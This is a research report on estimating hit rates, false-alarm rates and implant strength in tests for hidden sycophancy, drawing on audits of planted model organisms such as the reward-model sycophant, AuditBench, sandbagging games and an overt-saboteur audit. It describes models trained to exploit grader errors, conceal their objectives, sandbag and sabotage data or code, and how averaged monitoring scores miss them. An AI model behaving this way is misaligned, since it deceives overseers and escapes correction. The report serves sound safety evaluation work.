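# Error rates, implant strength and sample size in tests for hidden sycophancy in AI models

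## Planted sycophancy and why a test needs a known answer

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to a user in ways that make its answers less accurate or harm the user's interests. A sycophantic chatbot gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, or praises a business plan when it should warn the user about it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats politeness, empathy and genuine agreement as harmless in themselves, and counts a response as sycophantic when affirming the user replaces independent judgement or a correction the user needed.

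Researchers usually measure sycophancy by counting sycophantic responses. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks that record how often a model abandons a correct answer under rebuttal, echoes a user's stated opinions, or protects a user's self-image when giving personal advice. These rates don't identify the cause of the behaviour.

### Behaviour and motive

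Sycophancy can mean a motive as well as a behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects definitions of both kinds. A popular one from Sharma and colleagues defines it by behaviour, as responses that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. An older one from Ajeya Cotra describes people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term. This report calls that motive an approval motive, meaning a disposition to seek the approval of a user or an evaluator for its own sake. Saying that a model has a motive is a prediction about what it would do in other circumstances, and implies nothing about feelings.

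Sycophancy can probably arise without a motive to win approval, and imitating agreeable text may be enough to produce it. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then often to produce the answers that raters prefer (preference training). If sycophancy were mainly learned approval-seeking, most of it should appear during preference training. Yang and colleagues followed three open models through these stages. In all nine comparisons of model and benchmark, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that it had after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four.

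The wording of a response also reveals little about what produced it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted the model Gemma-2 to agree with people out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict, across 948 social situations. A classifier that read only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly. The perfect separation is less impressive than it sounds because the prompts themselves differed, but the figure was still 96.7% when the pressure came from the situation alone.

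This matters most after a developer has trained a model against sycophancy and its scores on sycophancy benchmarks have fallen. Training may have removed the motive, if there was one. Or the model may now behave as though graders dislike flattery, and would flatter again wherever they seemed to like it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) take the second possibility seriously in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that correctly anticipates its grader earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, so training cannot penalise the difference.

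Their own experiment tested honesty rather than sycophancy. They made two copies of a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Synthetic documents taught the first copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the second copy the reverse. The first copy broke an explicit promise in 87% of trials, and the second did so in 9%. Testing only the second copy would have made the model look honest. There is less evidence on sycophancy itself, though *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning both reduces and masks it.

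A developer might therefore want a test for the motive that remains. Such a test could question the model, inspect its activations or, as Højmark and colleagues did, alter its beliefs about graders. A negative result tells the developer little unless they know how often the test misses a motive that is present. They can't measure that rate on a model from ordinary training, because nobody can look up whether the model has the motive.

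### Organisms, clean models and blind audits

Researchers usually get around this by deliberately training a model to have a particular trait, so that they know the answer before they test it. Such a model is called a model organism, or organism for short, after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease. A clean model is a comparison model without the planted trait, though it may still show ordinary sycophancy, as most chatbots do. Researchers can also make a masked organism by training away an organism's visible sycophancy while the planted motive remains.

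Højmark and colleagues explain in their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that they checked their method this way because there is no ground truth for real models. They trained three organisms, each to be sycophantic towards one party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

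In a blind audit, one group trains the model organism, and a second group investigates it without knowing what was planted and submits a diagnosis. The first group then checks the diagnosis against what it planted. The best-known case is an organism built around sycophancy towards a grader. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since used the format on three models that it had trained to sabotage the company's work.

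### The reward-model sycophant

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, wanted to plant a motive in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and to have grounds for believing they had succeeded. They tried to make the model do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users would not want it. A reward model is a program that imitates human ratings and scores a chatbot's answers during training.

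The researchers first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, favouring unidiomatic variable names in Python code, and marking down health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. To make the model believe in these errors, they trained it on 522,670 documents they had generated about a fictional Oxford study that discovered them. After training, the model gave the correct option in multiple-choice questions about the study an average probability of 90%, up from 42%.

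The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and held out the other five. They first fine-tuned it on about 74,000 sample conversations, filtered to remove any in which a held-out error could have come up. After that, they used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reward model rewarded each of the 47 errors that a response exploited.

To see what the model had learned, the researchers sent it ordinary chat requests and calculated what share of the responses that could have exploited each error did so. The starting rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

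| Stage | Average rate, 47 trained errors | Average rate, 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku at the start | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the sample conversations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The right-hand column matters most. The model learned to exploit errors that nobody had shown it how to exploit, and by the end it exploited them more often than the errors it had practised.

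Reinforcement learning also trained the model to hide its objective. A quarter of the prompts at this stage tried to make the model reveal its objective, and any answer that mentioned reward-model errors received a large penalty. On new prompts of this kind, the share of answers that discussed such errors fell from 39% to 3%.

Four teams then audited the organism. To succeed, a team had to attribute the organism's odd behaviour to known reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them. Three teams had the training data, in which one part in ten thousand was synthetic documents, and all three succeeded. Their decisive discovery was finding those documents, which took them 1.5, 31 and 10 researcher-hours. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, but Marks and colleagues later found that searching the data by meaning,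 using the same phrase, would also have found the documents. The fourth team could only converse with the model. It spent more than 70 hours, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the objective.

### Habit or motive

The five held-out errors count as evidence of a motive because habit alone would not explain them. A model that had only acquired 47 habits would put chocolate in recipes, but it would have no reason to start adding a verse about the act of writing to the end of a poem, which was one of the five. Little connects these behaviours except the documents' claim that reward models rate them highly, and a model that pursues high scores would adopt them all. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, exploitation of the held-out errors rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the generalisation depended on the documents' claims about reward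 models.

This falls short of proof. A manual review found a few sample conversations that exploited held-out errors. When the researchers skipped the sample conversations, the held-out rate still rose, but reinforcement learning could have rewarded held-out behaviours that happened to appear alongside trained ones.

Højmark and colleagues raise a deeper problem with tests of this general kind. A model may respond to a planted belief for reasons unrelated to the grader. It may infer that users share the grader's preferences, or the documents may remind it of the behaviour. The fictional study explicitly reported that users disliked the behaviours, which counts against the first explanation. The second is harder to dismiss, because although an opening tag kept the documents' content apart from ordinary chat, reading the documents was enough to raise the rates in a version without the tag.

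The model might also have learned a narrower rule, roughly "do what the Oxford study describes". In a second test relevant to this possibility, Marks and colleagues showed the model a set of news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model preference, such as a preference for blocks of code, and then asked about a different article. As a control, they attributed the same preference to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Over training, the model came to favour the preferences of reward models over those of the control groups. However, some of that shift also appeared in the version trained without documents, and the researchers could not explain why.

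The same test looks even weaker in the open replication. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on the same documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Their organism also generalised to five held-out errors and hid its objective well. But with newly reported preferences it favoured reward models only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, whereas the Haiku organism had shifted by 11 points.

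Sheshadri and colleagues ran no blind audit, but others have since tested methods on the Llama organism. *Split Personality Training* (2026) found that the organism admitted to exploiting reward models 0% of the time under simple baseline questioning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) used an add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviours. With it, the organism reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, but never the pursuit of high scores that was supposed to unite them. The method could have failed, or the organism's motive could be less unified than its makers intended.

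On balance, the held-out errors are good evidence that the Haiku organism learned something more general than 47 habits, but weaker evidence that it seeks approval for its own sake. Marks and colleagues define an objective by behaviour alone: acting consistently with a goal across many settings, including ones absent from training. A model that pleased its grader to protect some further goal would also meet that definition.

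### Organisms that only flatter

A simpler organism is trained only on examples of flattery or deference. It is easier to make and closer to everyday sycophancy than the Haiku organism, in which only one of the five held-out errors, complimenting users who write in Chinese, resembles flattery. It provides an adequate known answer for a test meant to detect flattering behaviour.

The right answer is less clear for a test of motive, because researchers know what they demonstrated but not what the model learned from it. This becomes a bigger problem once they train the flattery away. If the test then finds no motive, it may have missed a hidden one, or the model may have had only a habit, which is now gone. With a model organism like that of Marks and colleagues, researchers could at least check whether the model still exploits the held-out errors. If it does, they have independent grounds for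 counting a negative result as a miss.

### From one audit to a measurement

To turn checks like these into a measurement, we need three quantities, and the Haiku audit supplies only part of each. The first is the pair of error rates, which are how often a test misses an organism and how often it wrongly flags a clean model. All four teams examined the same organism and knew from their instructions that it was one, so the audit gives no false-alarm rate. The second is implant strength, which is how far an organism's rate of the planted behaviour exceeds that of its clean counterpart. On the held-out errors, the Haiku organism's rate was 28 points above the original model's (45% against 17%), and nobody knows whether the successful teams would have caught an implant of five points. The third is the number of organisms. The four teams made four attempts at a single case, and although later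 collections contain dozens of organisms, many checks still rest on a handful. A test that has caught the only organism it was tried on might catch nine in ten others, or only four in ten.

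## Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To measure a test's error rates, researchers run it on models whose status they already know and sort the verdicts into four groups.

| | Test flags the model | Test passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted motive present | Hit | Miss |
| Planted motive absent | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate, which statisticians also call sensitivity, is the share of organisms that the test flags, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). The miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that the test flags, or false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes). Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so testing more organisms does not improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate.

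A developer needs both rates, since a test that flags every model has a perfect hit rate. Youden's J combines them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. It equals 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test that flags organisms and clean models equally often.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts of this kind for sandbagging, which means concealing one's true capabilities in an evaluation. One team trained two models to sandbag and three harmless decoys, and it could give any of them distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models further. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three decoys. The hit rate was 50%, the false-alarm rate was 100% and J was −0.5, so the team would have done better by flagging every model.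 As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, five models are too few to estimate either rate well, but an audit without decoys would have recorded only the hit rate.

The second team gave probabilities rather than verdicts. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each decoy, so an answer of 70% would have failed for either kind of model. A two-by-two table must count every answer as positive or negative, so researchers need a single threshold, which they should choose before they see the labels.

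### One verdict per model

Each model counts once in the table, however many prompts the test sends it. Error rates for single answers can differ greatly from error rates for models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model answers 100 questions, and that each answer from a clean model has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, independently of the others. If the test flags a model for a single suspicious answer, it will flag about 63% of clean models. With the same error rate per answer, a test that requires at least five suspicious answers will flag fewer than 1%.

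### Which models count as positives

If developers want to know whether an approval motive has survived training against sycophancy, the rows of the table depend on whether the model still has that motive, regardless of its visible behaviour.

| Model | Trained against sycophancy? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched organism | No | Positive |
| Masked organism | Yes | Positive |
| Clean model | No | Negative |
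| Clean model | Yes, in the same way | Negative |
| Supposedly cured organism | Yes | Uncertain |

Masked organisms are positives even though they no longer flatter anyone. If researchers counted them as negatives, missing the models a test is meant to find would count as a correct result. Researchers also need separate hit rates for masked and untouched organisms. A test that only counts flattering answers could catch every untouched organism and no masked ones. With equal numbers of each, the combined hit rate would be 50%, which would hide the test's complete failure on masked organisms.

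Unlike an ordinary clean model, a masked organism has a planted motive and has gone through extra training. A test might appear to detect the motive when it is only reacting to traces of the extra training. The second group of clean models is included to check for this. These models have had the same extra training, so a test that reacts to it should flag them too.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built a matched pair of models. They trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to endorse users' flawed reasoning when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and to point out the flaws otherwise. They trained a control on the same user messages, but with answers that always pointed out the flaws. They then tried ten ways of tricking the models into revealing the trait, such as writing the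 start of the answer for them. The two models showed the trait at indistinguishable rates.

The researchers' own method did distinguish the pair. They fine-tuned a small fraction of each model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of sycophancy, and the organism picked up the behaviour faster than the control. This is encouraging, but a difference within a pair isn't an error rate. An auditor with a single unknown model needs a threshold that works across models, and Kane and colleagues state that they haven't established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates.

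Their organism is useful for labelling because its makers know the trigger and can use it to check that the sycophancy is still there when an auditor finds none. Taylor and colleagues required a similar check. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the prompt contained a password. A masked organism also needs such evidence, because its positive label is correct only if the motive has survived. However, a trigger is weaker evidence of a motive than the Haiku organism's held-out errors.

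### Supposedly cured organisms

When researchers train an organism against sycophancy and then find no sign of the motive, it may still be there. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model of reinforcement learning to show that penalising detected cheating can replace open cheating with concealed cheating, so the number of flags can fall while the cheating continues.

These organisms have no certain label, and researchers can't use the test under evaluation to label them, because that would assume the test is right. Honest reporting leaves them out of both error rates and lists them on a separate line, with the number the test flagged, the removal method and any independent evidence that the removal worked.

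Readers can then see how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test flags 16 of 20 organisms known to have the motive, 2 of 20 clean models and 4 of 10 supposedly cured organisms. Without the supposedly cured organisms, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. If all ten of them still had the motive, including them would lower the hit rate to 20 in 30, or 67%. If none of them had it, including them would raise the false-alarm rate to 6 in 30, or 20%.

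### Verdicts and open-ended identification

The two-by-two table is for yes-or-no verdicts on a trait named in advance. Many audits, including the Haiku audit, are instead open-ended, and the auditor must work out what is wrong with a model without a list of candidates. Success rates on the two tasks aren't comparable, because tossing a coin gets half the yes-or-no verdicts right on average, whereas blind guessing would almost never identify an unusual hidden objective.

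Anthropic tried both tasks with AI agents in 2025. One agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent investigated the Haiku organism without being told what to look for. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when another program pooled many agents' findings. A third agent searched for any concerning behaviour and surfaced 7 of 10 planted ones, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it produced. The agents and the target models differed, so these figures don't show how much of the gap in results is due to the difficulty of identification.

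A developer who worries that a model still has an approval motive already knows what to look for, so a verdict on whether the motive is present is more directly useful than a score for identifying it. But much of the published evidence concerns identification, so it's important to understand what those scores can and can't show.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 organisms for open-ended identification. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of the behaviours are forms of sycophancy. Defer-To-Users models agree with users who are wrong, and Flattery models always praise the user in ways that seem appropriate. Models with a related behaviour, Contextual Optimism, give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Other behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or defending the dignity of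 inanimate objects, have little to do with sycophancy.

The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and later tell it that it was PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when asked, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of held-out prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%.

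In a second stage of training, the researchers therefore taught the models not to confess, again in two ways. Some models learned to imitate answers with any confession removed. The others learned from both these edited answers and the original confessions, which served as examples of what to avoid. Two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of concealing it give four training configurations, so the 14 behaviours required 56 models.

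An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited the models. By default, the agent could only write instructions for a model and chat with it. The researchers also tried adding twelve tools, one at a time. The agent made 896 runs with each tool, 16 per model. In each run, it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then submitted up to ten guesses. Another AI model counted the run as a success if any guess captured the planted behaviour.

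| What the agent could use besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Plain text continuation, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing (default agent) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a program that holds probing conversations | 30.9% |
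| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool had a helper model write 20 or 100 varied openings, which the organism continued as plain text outside the chat format. Much of the benefit came from the helper. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the first three techniques in the table, it did no better than the default. Success also varied widely with the training recipe.

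Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. The default agent reliably identified Flattery, which appears in ordinary replies, but identified Defer-To-Users in only 17 of 64 runs. The Petri transcripts raised that to 41 of 64, even though they lowered the agent's overall score. Because the 64 runs cover only four organisms, 17 successes could mean that the agent identified each organism about a quarter of the time, or that it always identified one and almost never the others. These two cases would lead to very different predictions for a new organism.

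### Why AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate

All 56 models contain a planted behaviour, so the bottom row of the two-by-two table is empty. The agent's task also keeps false alarms from showing up in the results. The agent is told that someone has planted a behaviour and is encouraged to report many candidates, and wrong guesses do not lower its score as long as one of the ten is right. If it received an unmodified model with these instructions, it would probably still submit a list of faults.

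An auditor who knew the 14 behaviours could submit the same ten for every model, without examining any, and succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%. An auditor can therefore score higher than the agent did with its best tool without being able to tell one model from another. The agent had no list of the behaviours, so its 58.0% does reflect real investigation.

False alarms do seem to occur. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models altered to be more honest often reported misalignment that they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. The agent also mistook Increasing Pep, a planted tendency to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, for sycophancy. AuditBench scores that mistake as a failure to identify the behaviour, but in a test for sycophancy it would be a false alarm. The researchers also didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so a model can have real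 faults besides the planted one. An agent that reports one of those gets no credit, although it may have described the model correctly.

Training can introduce faults into the organisms themselves. In their first set of transcripts, the researchers found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's next message. This appeared in about 20% of the sampled transcripts, almost all from models trained with the original confessions as negative examples. The researchers corrected the error in the training data that caused it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. A test could have caught the faulty organisms by this habit alone. Clean models with the same faulty training would have exposed the problem.

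A planted behaviour may also be too weak to justify labelling the model as having it. Kane and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench organisms from a second set, based on the smaller model Qwen3-14B. They set two requirements in advance. On prompts that should trigger the behaviour, an organism had to show it more than half the time, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the ordinary model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, and Defer-To-Users and Flattery both failed.

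This means that a test could miss a supposed sycophant because the model is only weakly sycophantic. It doesn't discredit the main AuditBench results, which come from the larger Llama models. Researchers should check the strength of their organisms before running the test and report how many they exclude. Kane and colleagues did both, and their method then separated all seven remaining organisms from the ordinary model. That result applies to clear cases, and the method might do worse on the six they left out.

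### Correcting for the AI judge

Checks like these depend on measured behaviour rates. Researchers usually measure these rates with an AI judge that reads each response and decides whether it shows the trait. The judge has its own sensitivity and specificity for classifying responses, which are separate from the test's error rates for classifying models.

Suppose that a judge is right about 95% of sycophantic responses and 95% of harmless ones, and that it marks 12% of a model's responses as sycophantic. The true rate is lower, because most of the responses are harmless and the judge wrongly marks one in twenty of them. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for this, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

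true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this invented example, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.90, or 7.8%. The formula comes from adding the sycophantic responses that the judge marks to the harmless ones it marks by mistake. Of 1,000 responses, about 78 are sycophantic, and the judge marks 74 of them. It also marks 46 of the 922 harmless ones, for a total of 120. More than a third of the marked responses are therefore harmless.

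Judge errors inflate low rates and depress high ones. If a judge has the same error rate on both classes, the bias changes direction at a true rate of 50%. The judge in an example from Lee and colleagues has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so it overstates every true rate below 75%. If it reported 30% sycophancy, the formula would give a true rate of zero, because the judge would wrongly mark 30% of answers as sycophantic even if none were.

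Implant strength is the difference between the organism's sycophancy rate and the clean model's. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, its false marks partly cancel, and the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the 95% judge, an organism that is sycophantic 40% of the time would score 41%, and a clean model that is sycophantic 10% of the time would score 14%. The measured implant strength would be 27 points, compared with a true strength of 30.

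To use the formula, researchers must estimate the judge's error rates from responses that people have labelled, and these estimates are themselves uncertain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If a judge is right only 60% of the time on each class, a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by five points. The paper also notes that reusing a judge's error rates on a new model assumes the judge errs in the same way on that model as on the one used to estimate the rates. An organism that flatters more subtly than the labelled examples would violate this assumption, so researchers should label some responses from both the organisms and the clean models.

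The same errors can affect AuditBench's headline scores, since an AI model judges whether a guess matches the planted behaviour. If that judge were right 95% of the time on both matches and non-matches (an invented figure), correcting for its errors would change the default agent's score from 35.5% to 33.9% and the best tool's from 58.0% to 58.9%. The ranking would stay the same. The formula corrects only the overall rate and can't identify which runs the judge misclassified.

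Very low observed rates need particular care, and masked organisms are designed to produce them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without human checks. This is slightly too strong, because a judge with known sensitivity does set a limit. If a judge were known to catch a fifth of sycophantic responses and flagged none of 1,000, the true rate would probably be below about 1.5%. But researchers seldom know a judge's sensitivity to the subtle flattery that might remain after training. They also need to measure sensitivity in the same unit as the observed rate. The paper's one-in-five figure is a share of patterns, whereas the judge's reported rate is a share of conversation turns, so the paper offers its corrected rates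 only as rough illustrations.

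## Clean models and the sources of false alarms

Ordinary training usually leaves some sycophancy in a clean model, and the amount varies widely. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of sycophancy in 17 ordinary models and found rates from 5.3% to 55.7%.

Researchers chose 600 everyday decisions in areas such as diet, personal finance and relationships, each with two defensible sides. They asked each model 30 times whether a choice was good or bad, and kept the topic for that model only if at least 80% of its answers were the same. In new conversations, a user expressed a preference opposite to the model's usual answer without giving a reason, and the model answered 30 more times. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it switched to the user's side.

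Gemini-3-Flash had the lowest rate and Mistral-7B the highest. Models from the same family could also differ greatly. Gemma-2-9B switched 8.1% of the time and the smaller Gemma-2-2B 51.7%. A single cut-off on this measure would therefore work badly. For example, a 30% cut-off would flag a clean Mistral-7B but miss a Gemini-3-Flash organism whose planted sycophancy had raised its rate by a hypothetical 20 points.

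Jiang and colleagues argue that a switch can only be sycophancy, because the user adds no relevant information. That claim is too strong for personal decisions, since whether a choice is good for someone can depend on whether they want it. Pooled across models, the rate was 39% for education and 32% for relationships, but only 7% for the environment, where preferences matter less. Some switches may also be due to chance, because a topic could pass the filter even if the model gave the other answer a fifth of the time.

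Baseline rates also depend on the questions. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small open models gave up a correct factual answer when a user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. The average rate ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3-8B to 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma-3-4B gave up correct answers on 20.0% of numerical problems and 96.4% of fact-checking questions. Researchers therefore need to measure the organism and its clean counterpart on the same questions.

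Sometimes the clean model shows as much of the trait as the organism. Anthropic checked Bloom, a program that builds behavioural tests, on ordinary Claude models and on versions instructed to show one of ten quirks. Bloom separated the two for nine of the quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the organism did, so the implant had added almost nothing for the test to detect.

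Tests of motive have a further problem, because nobody knows whether ordinary training has given a clean model an approval motive. If it has, a flag on that model is correct, but the two-by-two table counts it as a false alarm. The measured false alarm rate is therefore how often a test flags models without a *planted* motive. Researchers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can find out what else sets the test off.

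### Four kinds of control

Different clean models share different features with an organism, so a false alarm means something different on each.

| Control | What it shares with the organism | What a false alarm suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | The original model's habits | The test reacts to ordinary sycophancy |
| Neutral fine-tune by the same recipe | Side effects of fine-tuning | The test reacts to fine-tuning |
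| Model with an unrelated planted quirk | Side effects, plus some unusual behaviour | The test reacts to any oddity |
| Clean model with the same anti-sycophancy training | The training that masks an organism | The test reacts to traces of that training |

**The untouched base model** is the easiest control to obtain because it already exists. It also provides a simple way to check auditors that compare two models. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes giving such an auditor two identical models. The auditor should find no differences, and if it reports one anyway, it is responding to chance variation or to the expectation that there is something to find.

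The base model is an imperfect control because fine-tuning changes more than the planted trait. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base does not isolate the unusual differences that auditors want to find. Some of the other differences are damage. *your model organisms might be fried* reports that existing model organisms follow instructions less well than their base models and have less coherent preferences. Some also produce broken reasoning or repeat training data unprompted. A test that responded only to such damage could flag every organism and pass every base model without detecting sycophancy.

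**A neutral fine-tune** should have damage similar to the model organism's but no planted trait. This control matters even when the organism is carefully made. Sheshadri and colleagues examined three of the AuditBench models that they had retrained to correct an error. The three kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on instruction-following benchmarks but sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic. An auditor could easily mistake an invented fact for an attempt to please the user.

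What counts as neutral training for a control model depends on how the organism was trained. For an organism trained on demonstrations, researchers could keep the user messages and substitute ordinary answers. For one trained on synthetic documents, they could write the same number of documents about the same fictional model without mentioning flattery. The control for Kane and colleagues' Qwen3-8B sycophant was not quite neutral, because it was trained to point out flaws. That extra training in candour may partly explain why it later picked up sycophancy more slowly than the organism.

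**A model with an unrelated quirk** shows whether a test can tell sycophancy from other odd behaviour. AuditBench's agents failed to do this with the Increasing Pep models, whose growing enthusiasm they mistook for sycophancy. The summaries of the Petri transcripts described that enthusiasm directly, so the agents had the right evidence but misinterpreted it, and longer transcripts might not have helped. Enthusiasm resembles flattery, but a model can be very cheerful while telling users they are wrong.

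Quirks that resemble sycophancy, such as excessive warmth or politeness, make the most demanding controls. Correctly clearing a model that cheats on programming tasks is much weaker evidence that a test avoids false alarms. AuditBench could supply many controls of both kinds. Excluding Defer-To-Users, Flattery and Contextual Optimism leaves 11 behaviours, or 44 of the 56 models. One of these behaviours, Emotional Bond, is borderline because models with it try to make users attached to them. Before seeing the test's verdicts, researchers should decide whether that counts as seeking approval.

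**A clean model with the same anti-sycophancy training** matters most when the organisms are masked. Ma and colleagues trained ordinary models on pairs of answers to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back. On fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave up correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also corrected wrong answers less often when shown real evidence, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when it came as the user's own claim. A test that counts unusual resistance to changing answers as a sign of suppressed sycophancy would probably flag this model, although nobody had planted anything in it.

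The same procedure made Qwen3-8B *more* likely to give way on all four sets of questions, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Researchers therefore need to measure both the control and the organism after training, because they can't assume that the training worked on the control or that it worked equally well on both.

"The same training" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the same procedure or the same examples. Ma and colleagues built the training pairs from each model's own answers, so under their procedure an organism and a clean model would receive different examples. Giving both models identical examples makes the comparison easier to interpret, but the examples may suit one model better than the other. Researchers should state which approach they used.

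### How the choice of control changes the error rate

An audit at Anthropic shows how much can depend on the control, although the planted trait was sabotage rather than sycophancy. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it.

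The audit also included two benign models. One was the saboteurs' starting point, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra training on internal company knowledge. The other had further training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. These roughly correspond to an untouched base and a neutral fine-tune, but the second is an imperfect match because all three saboteurs had trained on transcripts and only one had also trained on documents.

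The automated auditor Petri held about 2,100 probing conversations with each model and produced scores and a summary report. A researcher with a similar role in the company's real audits then had two hours to read the results and judge the models without knowing which was which. He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for both benign models.

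On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained on the most blatant examples. It usually recognised sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence did not show up in the overall summary or the average scores. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An average sycophancy score could similarly miss a model that flatters in only a few situations.

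The averages failed partly because the benign models also misbehaved. Both scored worse than production Sonnet 4.5, and one gave a clearly misleading report when acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the production model. Their scores imply roughly these results for two possible thresholds on average misalignment.

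| Threshold | Saboteurs flagged | Benign fine-tunes flagged | Production Sonnet 4.5 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above production Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Just above the benign fine-tunes | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | No |

With the lower threshold, the hit rate is 100%, but the false-alarm rate depends on which models are used as the clean ones. It is zero if production Sonnet 4.5 is the only clean model and 100% if the benign fine-tunes are the clean models. Youden's J therefore falls from 1 to 0, even though the saboteurs, their scores and the threshold are the same in both calculations.

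Production Sonnet 4.5 is still a useful control, because a developer wants to know how often a test will flag production models. But comparing against it can't show that the test detected sabotage rather than the erratic behaviour that all five models shared. A real saboteur that emerged from production training might lack that behaviour and be harder to find. Researchers should therefore report a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of clean model, or at least say which clean models a single rate comes from.

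### Decoys in the sandbagging game

In the sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, one team could deliberately make benign models look suspicious, whereas those in Anthropic's audit looked that way by accident. Taylor and colleagues did not let a benign model perform more than five percentage points worse than the model it came from on any evaluation in the game. A referee also checked that it showed no visible signs of being malign.

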